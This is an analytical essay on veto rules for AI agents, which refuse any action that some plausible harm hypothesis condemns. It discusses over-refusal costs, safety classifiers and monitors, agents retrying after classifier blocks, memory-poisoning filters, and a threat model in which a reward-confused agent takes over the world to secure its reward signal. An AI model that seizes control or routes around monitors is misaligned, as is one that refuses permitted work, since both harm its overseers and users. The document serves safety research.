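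An absorbed hypothesis adds no protection while the hypotheses that absorb it remain in the set, but it may be useful as a reserve. If the designers pruned H2, the fifth hypothesis would still block action 3. A hypothesis makes the agent safer immediately only if it condemns a harmful action that all the others permit. It does this without making the agent needlessly cautious if everything it newly condemns is harmful. H2 is an example, since the only action it alone condemns is the harmful action 3. An agent can detect absorption by comparing lists of condemned actions, without knowing which actions are harmful.

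### Losing actions and losing goals

An agent that loses most of its actions may still be able to reach most of its goals. Suppose 100 independent hypotheses have left 13 per cent of harmless actions permitted, and any of 20 harmless actions would achieve a given goal. If the verdicts on these actions are independent, the chance that all 20 are vetoed is 0.87²⁰, or about 6 per cent, so at least one is permitted about 94 per cent of the time.

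Long plans, by contrast, are easily blocked. If a plan has 20 steps and each is independently permitted with probability 0.95, the whole plan is permitted only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰), even though only one action in twenty is vetoed. Alternatives help here too, and two independent ways to carry out each step raise the figure to 95 per cent. But they cannot make up for a very small permitted set. If only 13 per cent of actions are permitted, a 20-step plan with 20 alternatives at each step can be completed about 30 per cent of the time. After 500 independent hypotheses, even a one-step goal with 20 alternatives can be achieved less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

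In software tasks, an agent can often replace a blocked action with another that works. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks potentially risky actions before the agent carries them out. The classifier is a single judge rather than a set of hypotheses, but it also blocks some harmless actions by mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent in a test on 10,000 real actions. If false alarms were independent and each one ended the session, only 45 per cent of sessions with 200 harmless actions would finish. Instead, the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking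 the user to approve actions. At one customer, Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included at least one block, though some of these blocks were presumably correct.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured a similar effect in an agent's memory. The study tested four filters meant to catch false memories planted by attackers, using ordinary conversations with no planted memories. Two of the filters rejected nothing, so they added no rejections when Bhowmik combined all four. Another used a language model to judge each retrieved memory and dropped 2.2 per cent of them. Since the agent retrieved ten memories for each question, 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. Independent drops would have affected about 20 per cent, so the losses were somewhat clustered. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy in the agent's answers, although the test could have missed a loss of two or three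 percentage points.

The 20 ways to reach a goal are seldom fully independent, though. A hypothesis that a particular tool is harmful may rule out one or two of them, but a hypothesis that the result itself is harmful rules out them all. For example, the heartbeat definition of death rules out heart transplants whatever technique the surgeons use. If each of 100 hypotheses independently ruled out 2 per cent of goals, only 13 per cent would remain, however many ways there were to reach each one.

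Several hypotheses can also together rule out a goal that none of them rules out alone. Suppose a delivery robot can reach a house either over a bridge or past a school. If one hypothesis rules out the bridge and another rules out the school road, the robot has a route under either hypothesis but none under both. Control engineers call a system *nonblocking* if it can still complete its task whatever it has done so far. *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* (Masopust, 2017) gives an example of two nonblocking components that block when combined.

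If the components share no events, the combination is always nonblocking. If they do share events, checking for blocking is in general PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. No known method is efficient in every case, though Masopust cites software that has checked several practical systems with 100 million states. An agent with many hypotheses may therefore not know that a new one has made a goal unreachable until it is partway through a plan and has no permitted next step.

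### How much real objections overlap

Safeguards on language models provide some evidence about how much vetoes overlap. Refusing a request whenever any one of several safeguards flags it is a small-scale veto rule. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests. Used alone, each safeguard led to between 8 and 39 refusals. Across all seven, 60 requests were refused at least once, halfway between the 39 expected if the refusals had overlapped completely and the 81 expected if they had been independent.

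Part of this overlap comes from the language model itself, which refused eight of the requests without any safeguard. If every safeguard's total includes those eight, then assuming the remaining refusals are independent gives an expected count of 68 instead of 81. In that case, the safeguards' own objections were closer to independent than the first comparison suggests.

With all seven safeguards running together, the system refused 83 requests, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard running alone. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or the request, which also affected what the others evaluated. Harm hypotheses would not interact this way if each were used only to permit or veto a fixed action.

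When false alarms are rare, two monitors together flag nearly as many harmless requests as the sum of their separate totals, even if their false alarms overlap considerably. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1 per cent of a pool of 10,000 harmless requests. In each of two reported pairs, the monitors together flagged 1.8 per cent. They therefore shared about a fifth of their false alarms, roughly 20 times as many as if they were independent, but their combined total was still close to the 2 per cent they would have flagged with no overlap.

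These are small collections of safeguards, and a large set of plausible hypotheses could behave differently, depending largely on the form of the hypotheses. Suppose each hypothesis is that a drug is harmful above a certain dose, and they differ only about the dose. Then a thousand hypotheses rule out only the doses that the one with the lowest limit rules out by itself. But if each hypothesis is that doses between a lower and an upper limit are harmful, any number of them can each rule out a narrow range that no other hypothesis does.

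Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, measure this difference with the *star number*. This is the length of the longest list of cases such that, for some central hypothesis, each case has another hypothesis that disagrees with the central one about that case and no other on the list. The star number is 2 for single limits, because a limit can have one stricter neighbour and one laxer one. Only the stricter one adds a refusal. The star number is unlimited for ranges and for rules that compare a weighted sum of two or more quantities with a limit. If every range must cover at least 2 per cent of the scale, the star number for ranges falls to about 100.

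Hypotheses that are each nearly right can still forbid many harmless actions together. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes the disagreement coefficient, which tracks how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as hypotheses get closer to the truth. Suppose each hypothesis is wrong about at most 2 per cent of cases. If each sets a single limit beyond which actions are harmful, together they can wrongly forbid at most 2 per cent of cases. But if each sets a range within which actions are harmful, and the true range is very narrow, they can forbid every harmless case.

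### New situations and new kinds of objection

Most accounts of harm depend on many features of a situation, so their form does not force them to overlap. Shared training examples do more than form to keep them in agreement. Every hypothesis in the set must classify the known safe examples as safe, and most will probably classify very similar actions as safe too. In unfamiliar situations the hypotheses may diverge, as the old and new definitions of death did, and veto different actions. Real harm hypotheses are therefore likely to resemble the case in which half the actions were routine, with few vetoes of familiar actions and many separate vetoes of new ones.

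*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) proves a related result for an idealised agent that plans for the worst among several models of the world. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with a probability as close to 1 as its designers want, it avoids causing any unprecedented event up to a chosen level of complexity. It does not need a definition of "bad" to do this. It still performs at least as well as its mentor, so its caution does not stop it from doing useful work that has a precedent. An agent that processes invoices might lose very little by avoiding unprecedented events, but one that designs new drugs could lose most of its value.

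New hypotheses also overlap less if they come from a more inventive source. A program that proposes slightly different dose limits will mostly produce hypotheses that veto actions already ruled out. A more inventive one will find kinds of harm that no existing hypothesis covers. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) uses the term *moral breadth* for the range of beings, groups and timescales that an agent treats as morally relevant. This range can widen from people to animals, ecosystems and future generations. A hypothesis that covers harm to fish might veto a factory that warms a river, while one that covers harm to people 200 years from now might veto a project that produces long-lived waste. These harms are largely unrelated, so the hypotheses will often veto different actions.

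The grounds for objection may also grow faster than the number of beings whose welfare counts. In Kanwal and colleagues' model, welfare depends on how each entity fares and on how pairs of entities interact. Doubling the number of entities from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

Designers need this kind of inventiveness to protect against harms they have not thought of, because near-copies of existing hypotheses add little new protection. But inventiveness also raises the conservatism cost. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* makes the same point about safeguards. It calls a diverse safeguard "the expensive kind" when safeguards are judged by their separate refusals, because it refuses harmless requests that the others would have let through.

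## How evidence restores permissions

New evidence can enlarge the set of permitted actions, which new hypotheses can only shrink. When an example refutes a hypothesis, any action that only that hypothesis vetoed becomes permitted. The number of examples an agent needs before it can do most harmless things depends on how many hypotheses it starts with and what form they take. Learning theorists have worked out this dependence for *selective classification*, in which a program may decline to classify a case.

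### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the strictest version, in which the program must never misclassify a case it answers. The program starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is correct. It receives *m* correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from one source, and discards every hypothesis that gets any of them wrong. It then answers a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. The correct hypothesis always remains, so a unanimous answer is always right. Coverage here refers to new cases from the same source.

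According to El-Yaniv and Wiener's Theorem 7, no other rule that is certain to avoid errors can cover more. Suppose another rule also answers a case on which two remaining hypotheses, h1 and h2, disagree, and its answer matches h1. The examples fit h2 equally well. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a source for which h2 is correct, which has some chance of producing exactly these examples and which occasionally produces the disputed case. With that source, the other rule sometimes receives the same examples, gives the same answer and is wrong.

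The same argument applies to the veto. If a rule permits an action that is harmful under one of the remaining hypotheses, it permits harm whenever that hypothesis is true. So the veto permits the most actions of any rule that is certain never to permit a harmful one. With the same hypotheses and evidence, an agent can be less conservative only by accepting some risk.

### How many examples it takes

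Theorem 8 gives a minimum coverage for a list of *N* hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − [0.693 × *N* + ln(1/δ)] / *m*

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If there are fewer distinct cases than hypotheses, the number of cases replaces *N*.

In the proof, a group of hypotheses counts as divided if its members all agree on at most a fraction 1 − ε of cases. A divided group survives intact only if every example falls where its members agree, because any other example refutes at least one of them. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). There are at most 2ᴺ groups, so the chance that any divided group survives is at most 2ᴺ × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. The remaining hypotheses also form a group, so if no divided group has survived, they all agree on more than a fraction 1 − ε of cases.

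The table below gives the numbers for 10,000 examples and a δ of 0.05. The last column is for an ordinary learner, which picks any one hypothesis that fits the examples and answers every case.

| Hypotheses | Guaranteed coverage if all must agree | Maximum error rate of an ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 0.12% |
| 20,000 | no guarantee | 0.13% |

The ordinary learner's error rate is at most [ln *N* + ln(1/δ)] / *m*, a bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener credit to Haussler. For a given error rate, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so going from 10,000 hypotheses to 20,000 barely changes the requirement. Under unanimity, the requirement grows with the number of hypotheses itself. To guarantee 93 per cent coverage with 20,000 hypotheses, the program would need about 200,000 examples.

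The difference arises because an ordinary learner relies on a single hypothesis, so it does well enough as long as no surviving hypothesis is badly wrong. Under unanimity, thousands of surviving hypotheses can each be wrong about a different tiny share of cases, and the program must abstain on all of those cases.

A better proof could not remove this conservatism, because Corollary 13 shows that for some hypotheses and some sources of examples, the abstentions grow in proportion to *N*. The construction uses hypotheses that each single out one case. Suppose an agent has 10,000 possible actions and the hypotheses "only action 1 is harmful", "only action 2 is harmful" and so on, plus the hypothesis that nothing is harmful, which is true. Learning that action 7 is harmless refutes one hypothesis and restores one action. After 10,000 examples drawn evenly at random, the agent still refuses the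 roughly 37 per cent of actions that have never come up. With 20,000 actions and the same number of examples, it would still refuse about 61 per cent.

### From agreement to the veto

Coverage also counts unanimous refusals, so it does not directly measure what the agent may do. It still limits over-refusal, because the true hypothesis and at least one other disagree on every over-refused case. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, over-refusals make up at most 7 per cent of all cases. If only half of all cases are harmless, over-refusals could still make up 14 per cent of the harmless ones.

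The veto can do much better than this limit, because disagreement about an action that really is harmful costs nothing. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, analyses a method called the Closure algorithm, which answers yes only if every remaining hypothesis does. If "yes" means "safe", this is the veto rule. His result requires the hypotheses to be *closed under intersection*: the actions that two hypotheses both call safe must be exactly the safe actions of some hypothesis on the list. In that case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of cases that the agent wrongly refuses is at most

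[21*d* + 16 ln(3/δ)] / *m*

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. The formula does not depend on the number of hypotheses, which may be infinite. For example, suppose an action is safe if five quantities, such as temperature and pressure, each lie within some unknown range. The VC dimension is then 10, and after 10,000 examples the agent over-refuses in at most 2.8 per cent of cases. It permits any action inside the smallest box that contains all the known safe examples, and this box soon fills most of the box formed by the true ranges.

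If each hypothesis says that a single action is harmful, the sets of safe actions are not closed under intersection. Every action except 1 and 2 is safe under both "only action 1 is harmful" and "only action 2 is harmful", but no hypothesis on the list has exactly two harmful actions. An agent can therefore learn the boundaries of one safe region from fairly little evidence, but it needs far more to rule out isolated hazards that might be anywhere.

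The agent can avoid going through its hypotheses one by one by using a shortcut that El-Yaniv and Wiener describe. Applied to the veto, the shortcut is to label the proposed action "harmful", add it to the examples, and check whether any hypothesis fits them all. If one does, it vetoes the action. Fast methods exist for this check when the hypotheses are linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a limit.

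### Infinitely many hypotheses

Theorem 8 guarantees nothing if the list of hypotheses is infinite, and Theorem 14 gives an extreme example. All cases lie on two arcs in a plane that bulge towards each other. The hypotheses are all the straight lines, each of which classifies points by the side they fall on, and the true line runs between the arcs. Because the arcs are curved, some line always cuts a new point off from its neighbours and still fits every example, so the program abstains on every new point, however many examples it has seen. If one arc consists of harmless actions, an agent under the veto can only repeat actions that it already knows to be safe. An ordinary learner with 10,000 examples would very probably be wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

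The same hypotheses cause far fewer abstentions when the cases come from a mixture of Gaussians, which are clouds of points dense in the middle and thin at the edges. Most new points then fall among earlier ones. Only the outermost examples restrict which lines still fit, and their expected number grows very slowly. Corollary 33 shows that the share of abstentions shrinks at least as fast as (ln *m*)^(*k*²) / *m*, where *m* is the number of examples and *k* is the number of features.

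This expression approaches zero slowly. With three features and 10,000 examples it is about 48,000, and it limits a share of cases only once it falls below 1. Actual coverage may be much better, but the theorem does not prove that.

### When abstention fades

The star number is the largest number of cases that can each have a separate dissenting hypothesis. It determines whether abstention fades as examples accumulate, regardless of their source. Hanneke proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypotheses remaining after *m* examples disagree on at most a share [21*s* + 16 ln(3/δ)] / *m* of cases, where *s* is the star number. If each hypothesis is a single dose limit, *s* is 2, and after 10,000 examples they disagree on at most 1.1 per cent of cases. If each is a harmful range that covers at least 2 per cent of the scale, *s* is about 100 and the figure is 22 per cent. If the star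 number is infinite, then for any number of examples, some source spreads its cases over a much longer list, where each case has its own dissenting hypothesis that no other case on the list can refute.

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) describe what this means for a program that meets cases one at a time and learns the correct label after each. With a single dose limit, the program abstains only if a dose falls between the highest known safe dose and the lowest known harmful one. That gap closes quickly, so the program abstains on average about 18 times in its first 10,000 cases. In general, the abstention rate is guaranteed to fade for every source of cases only if the star number is finite. Goel and colleagues add that it is infinite for most kinds of hypotheses people want to use. The program can still do well with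 these hypotheses, because the star number concerns the worst possible source. Straight-line boundaries, for example, have an infinite star number but work well when cases follow a Gaussian distribution.

Goel and colleagues also let an adversary insert cases from outside the usual source. The unanimous rule still makes no errors on these, but nothing limits how many of them it declines to answer. Similarly, when an agent moves to a new kind of work, the veto remains as safe as before, but the permissions the agent gained in its old work may be of little use.

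These results all assume that the labels are correct. When some are wrong, even the true hypothesis may misclassify an example, so it would be dangerous to discard a hypothesis for one mistake. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, keep every hypothesis whose error rate on the examples is close to the lowest. Where these all agree, their answer very probably matches the answer of the best hypothesis on the list, though it may still be wrong. Even in favourable problems, more data lowers their upper bound on the abstention rate only to a level roughly proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate, not to zero.

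### Who supplies the examples

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applied the unanimous rule to two standard image collections. His hypotheses are classifiers whose confidence can change only at a limited rate as images become less alike, so a labelled image can settle the labels of others that resemble it. A few labelled images settled the labels of some of the rest. Khosravani stresses that the method certifies that the hypotheses he allows agree on a label, not that the label is correct.

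He also proves that no hypothesis drops out when the program adds its own unanimous answers to the examples. Similarly, when an agent is under the veto, every remaining hypothesis already predicts that a permitted action is harmless, so the agent refutes none of them by taking the action and finding no harm. Its own safe record therefore does not extend its permissions, however long that record is.

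Someone else must therefore label the disputed actions. CAL, an algorithm Hanneke also analyses, requests a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each label rules out at least one of them.

An agent can safely ask for help less often over time only under some conditions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor, and measures success by the overall chance of never causing a catastrophe. In general, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause one. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that a program could learn if there were no risk of catastrophe, the agent can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts alone when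 its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and asks otherwise.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that combines a plausible set with a mentor and does not need independent examples. The agent's hypotheses are models of the world that predict what it will observe and how much reward, between 0 and 1, it will receive. The agent adds hypotheses to the plausible set in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. In the earlier example, hypotheses A to E had posteriors of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, so a β of 0.9 admits A, B and C, and a β of 0.97 also admits D. The agent then calculates each plan's expected future reward under every model in the set, and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward is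 highest.

Here, choosing the plan with the best worst case works much like a veto, because no reward can be below zero. If one top model predicts zero reward forever after an action, any plan that begins with that action gets the lowest possible score. If every plan scores zero, the agent lets the mentor choose, which takes the place of the null action.

The agent also defers to the mentor at other times, which is how it learns. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, weighted by probability, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case figure for its own reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.

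As observations accumulate, each model either loses its probability or comes to predict the results of the agent's and the mentor's actual actions as well as the true model does. The agent's worst-case estimate of its own plan's value then approaches the true value. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.

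The agent can also outdo its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, though heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and take a model that matches the true one exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. Call it the doom model for E. Until E happens, the doom model predicts every observation as well as the truth does, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the doom model stays among the top models, and any plan that starts by causing E scores zero. The agent then either does something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes E before there is a precedent is at most

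(1 − β) / (prior probability of the doom model)

If the doom model has a prior of one in a million and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999995. More complicated events have less probable doom models and need a higher β. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a long time before the agent takes over, which would raise the probability of the true model and, with it, that of the doom model.

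The proof works for any sufficiently simple event, good or bad. The first cure of a disease has a doom model, as does the first engineered plague, and nothing the agent observes beforehand can count against either model. If the mentor brings about the cure and the rewards continue, that refutes the doom model for the cure. Evidence can therefore restore the agent's permission to cause an unprecedented event only after the mentor has caused it.

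The theorems on reward and deferral put no limit on how long the process takes, and the calculations are far too large for realistic settings. Cohen wrote in a forum post about the paper that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act. He did not know how useful such an agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, commented under the post that the agent might defer to its mentor forever.

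### Hypotheses that data cannot separate

A doom model is an artificial example of a hypothesis that fits ordinary data exactly as well as the truth does. Cohen's post gives a more natural example. An agent on a computer in Oxford might suppose that its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. As long as satisfied operators press the right keys, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly. An agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis would take over the world, if it could, to make sure the right keys were pressed. A pessimistic agent whose top models also include the satisfaction hypothesis would expect little reward from a takeover. Cohen guesses that this protection needs a much lower β than the theorem requires for an event such as everyone's death.

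"Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" are related in the same way. Bengio and colleagues used this pair to show how faulty records can make the true hypothesis less probable, but the pair also makes the agent too conservative when the records are accurate. The two hypotheses then agree about nearly everything in the agent's ordinary experience, so coverage can be close to 100 per cent. No amount of ordinary data can show which hypothesis is right about the few actions where they differ. One of these actions is tampering with the log, which the agent should refuse. Others are harmless, such as adding a late entry for an old accident that somebody forgot to report. "Harm was recorded" vetoes that entry because it is a new record of harm.

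Unusual data can separate some pairs of hypotheses. A single correctly labelled photograph of a husky in the desert would show whether the gate should respond to the animal or to the sand. The equivalent test for harm and its record would be an accident that nobody recorded. But somebody would have to tell the agent about the accident, and if any report that reaches the agent counts as a record, both hypotheses would still fit the result.

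Designers could remove one of the two hypotheses, but they would be relying on their own judgement, not on evidence the agent could check. If they removed "harm occurred" by mistake, the agent would lose its objection to hiding an accident. Keeping both would barely restrict a delivery robot, but an agent that maintains accident records might have to refuse much of its job.

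## Whether a large enough set forbids everything

Some hypotheses survive any amount of ordinary evidence, and each may go on blocking a few harmless actions for as long as the agent runs. An agent that holds enough of them might have nothing left to do. The argument for this conclusion has two premises:

1. For every action other than the null action, at least one hypothesis in the plausible set calls it harmful.
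2. One such hypothesis is enough to block the action.

If both are true, the agent can only stop or stay silent. A further premise threatens even that:

3. At least one hypothesis in the plausible set calls the null action harmful.

The veto rule exempts the null action, so premise 3 does not change what the agent does. But it weakens the claim that the agent is safe, because if the premise holds, whatever the agent does is harmful according to some credible account of harm. Without the exemption, the rule would forbid every option and so could not guide the agent's choice.

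In the example with ten actions, premise 1 is false because no hypothesis condemns actions 8, 9 and 10. Three more hypotheses, each condemning a different one of these actions, would make it true, but so would one hypothesis that condemned all three. Which actions the hypotheses condemn therefore matters more than how many hypotheses there are. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued about much the same problem in human decisions.

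### Remote effects of ordinary acts

The closest argument in ethics is in MacAskill and Mogensen's *The Paralysis Argument* (2019; journal version 2021), which begins with a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who in turn affects later conceptions. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal, so roughly one driver in 100 is involved in a fatal accident. Once the drive has changed the identities of several hundred later drivers, it has very probably changed who dies on the roads, causing some deaths and preventing others. Nobody can foresee who will be affected, or has any reason to expect more of one than of the other.

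The moral part of the argument uses two principles accepted by most opponents of consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged only by their results. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. According to the harm-benefit asymmetry, the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for giving them an equal benefit. Together, these principles explain why most people think a rescuer may not run over one person on a narrow path to reach five who are drowning.

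MacAskill and Mogensen deny that there is a similar bonus for providing benefits oneself. Someone with a single vial of medicine could use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five, and clearly ought to let the five be saved.

A simple example shows how the principles combine. Suppose that a death one causes counts as −2, a death one allows as −1, and a life saved as +1 either way. Suppose also that 1,000 remote deaths and 1,000 remote rescues will follow whether a person drives or sits still, and that the person causes the deaths by driving but only allows them by sitting still. Driving then scores −1,000 and sitting still scores zero. Almost no foreseeable benefit of driving, such as getting groceries, outweighs that difference, so people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the principles.

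In *Chaos and Constraints*, Nye (2014) had reached a harsher conclusion with a similar argument. Even a hermit who only tends a garden will set off many unpredictable chains of events over a lifetime, and some of them will kill people. Nye argues that any plausible constraint on harming would therefore require people to let themselves waste away or to kill themselves, and concludes that such constraints are implausible after all. He also mentions earlier arguments by Shelly Kagan, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith that absolute constraints, which no benefit can outweigh, lead to paralysis whenever there is risk.

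The veto is closer to an absolute constraint than to a weighty one, because no benefit offsets an objection. An agent bound by it is therefore easier to paralyse than the people in MacAskill and Mogensen's argument. If an action is harmful whenever it leaves someone worse off, an accurate model of the world will predict harm from nearly every action with a probability close to 1. The true hypothesis would then block everything by itself, and a larger plausible set could not make matters worse. The conservatism cost would be zero, since an agent that knew the true account of harm would be just as paralysed. Such a definition of harm cannot guide an agent, so the replies to the paralysis argument are also proposals for what a harm hypothesis should count as harm.

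### Leaving some harms out

The philosopher James Lenman defends ignoring effects that nobody could foresee, but "foreseeable" is hard to define. If it means "above some fixed probability", then a person may press a button that has slightly less than that probability of killing someone, and may still press it if it has the same probability of killing a million people. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that any sensible threshold must depend on how bad the outcome is, which means that remote effects can count again.

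Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, makes a different objection. Someone who tips an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous, acts wrongly because they can foresee that somebody will suffer, even though they cannot predict who or when. A driver who has read about remote effects can likewise foresee that somebody will suffer.

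Leaving out harms that pass through other people's choices does not work either. An arms trader who sells weapons to a murderous dictator does wrong even though the dictator gives the orders. An AI agent with this exemption could explain how to make a poison to anyone who asked, because the user would be the one to administer it. The length of the causal chain also cannot matter in itself. Nye imagines a driver who can reach five drowning people by either of two roads. Taking the first would kill one person directly, and taking the second would kill four people through a machine with hundreds of parts. A rule that covered only direct harms would require the driver to take the second road.

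In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell discusses David O'Brien's suggestion that the constraint should cover only harms people intend or use as a means. Drivers do not intend the deaths that follow centuries later, so they may drive. Chappell points out that this would also permit running over the one person on the path, whose death does nothing to help the five. He suspects that moral intuitions here mostly depend on how vivid a harm is, and doubts that vividness justifies giving some harms more weight. Nye had already given a counterexample in which someone can save five patients either by taking the organs of one healthy person or by running over four people on the way to fetch a drug. If only intended harm is forbidden, the rescuer must kill the four.

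Restricting the veto to intended harm would end the paralysis but also remove most of the protection. Designers mainly want harm hypotheses to catch side effects, such as a robot knocking a vase off a conveyor belt while carrying out an innocent task. The robot does not intend to break the vase, so the restricted veto would not block the action.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another solution. If people aimed every action at improving the very long-term future, they would be weighing remote benefits against remote harms, and the argument would no longer require them to do nothing. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this makes morality extremely demanding. It also does not help an agent under the veto, because that agent is not allowed to weigh benefits against an objection.

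### Comparing the risk with doing nothing

The most promising reply compares an action with inaction. Unruh imagines a rock lying on the rail of a motorway bridge, likely to fall soon. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment and so onto a different car. She may cause a death, but she has not raised any driver's risk. Unruh argues that the reason against doing harm is much weaker in such cases, and that remote effects are among them. For any particular person living 200 years from now, a trip to the supermarket today is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Her later article *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defends the same solution.

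MacAskill and Mogensen had tried to block this kind of reply with the example of an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that saves a greater number of passengers. Everyone in town is safer overall with the ambulance, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh answers that a lower risk of one harm should not cancel out a higher risk of a different harm. The ambulance raises each resident's risk of being run over, even if it also raises their chance of surviving an accident. The supermarket trip does not raise anyone's risk of any kind of harm.

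A harm hypothesis can adopt this standard by objecting only when an action raises someone's risk above what it would be under the null action. LawZero's guardrail makes a similar comparison when it subtracts the log-odds of harm if the system stays silent. The true hypothesis then no longer condemns every action. But Unruh's reply depends on possible increases and decreases in risk balancing out, and the veto does not let them balance if they belong to different hypotheses. Consider two hypotheses about one person's risk of death:

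| Hypothesis | Risk if the agent acts | Risk if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2% | 1% |
| Y | 1% | 2% |
| Average, if equally likely | 1.5% | 1.5% |

An agent that averages the hypotheses finds no increase in risk and may act. Under the veto, X blocks the action, and Y would block the null action if that were not exempt. A single hypothesis with the average figures in both columns would block neither action.

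When an action's effects are truly unforeseeable, each hypothesis should include that uncertainty. There is no known mechanism by which going shopping today would endanger a particular person in 200 years more than staying at home would. A hypothesis that predicted a difference anyway would be one of a vast number of equally arbitrary hypotheses, which a minimum probability for entering the plausible set could exclude. When there are real reasons on both sides, X and Y may both be credible. For example, one theory may predict that a new pesticide will poison farm workers, and another that it will save them from a worse one. Unruh's comparison therefore prevents paralysis over distant butterfly effects but not over ordinary scientific disputes.

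MichaelStJules proposed related limits in a comment on Pablo's 2021 forum post *Mogensen & MacAskill, 'The paralysis argument'*. An act might be acceptable if each person's chance of suffering a given degree of harm stays below some threshold, if each person's expected harm stays below some threshold, or if nobody is worse off in expectation than if the agent did nothing. The first two limits would allow a small increase in risk, so a hypothesis like X would block the action only if the increase was large enough.

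Limits on the risk to each person can allow many deaths, because small risks add up. An action that gives each of eight billion people a one in a million chance of dying would pass a limit of one in 100,000, but it would be expected to kill 8,000 people. Such limits can also reward ignorance, as a comment under *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* points out. If one bottle in a million contains poison, each customer's risk is tiny. Finding out who will get that bottle pushes that customer's risk over the limit, so an agent that wants to ship the bottles has a reason not to find out. Contractualists, who ask which principles people could reasonably reject, have a similar problem. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, notes that judging principles by people's prospects gives weight to irrelevant information about identity, while judging them by outcomes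 leads to implausible verdicts about risks spread across society.

### Whether doing nothing is safe

The distinction between doing and allowing harm helps to create the paralysis in ethics, but for the veto it is the most obvious justification for exempting the null action, because an agent that only stands by may allow harm but does none. The exemption is sound only as far as this holds, and there are clear exceptions. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move, so you kill that person if you lie still.

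Bennett's own theory would extend such exceptions a long way. He looks for the weakest fact about someone's behaviour that is needed to explain an outcome. If that fact rules out most ways the person could have moved, the person made the outcome happen. Keeping still rules out nearly every movement, so anything that depends specifically on a person's stillness is that person's doing. A whole future history might depend on someone's stillness in this way.

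MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single event in that history need do so, because each might also have occurred after most other choices. They add a well-known counterexample in which Henry is in a sealed room, and if he stays still, dust will settle, close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. If Henry stays still because he is daydreaming, it sounds wrong to say he killed Bill. But they admit they do not know exactly what makes the earthquake case different.

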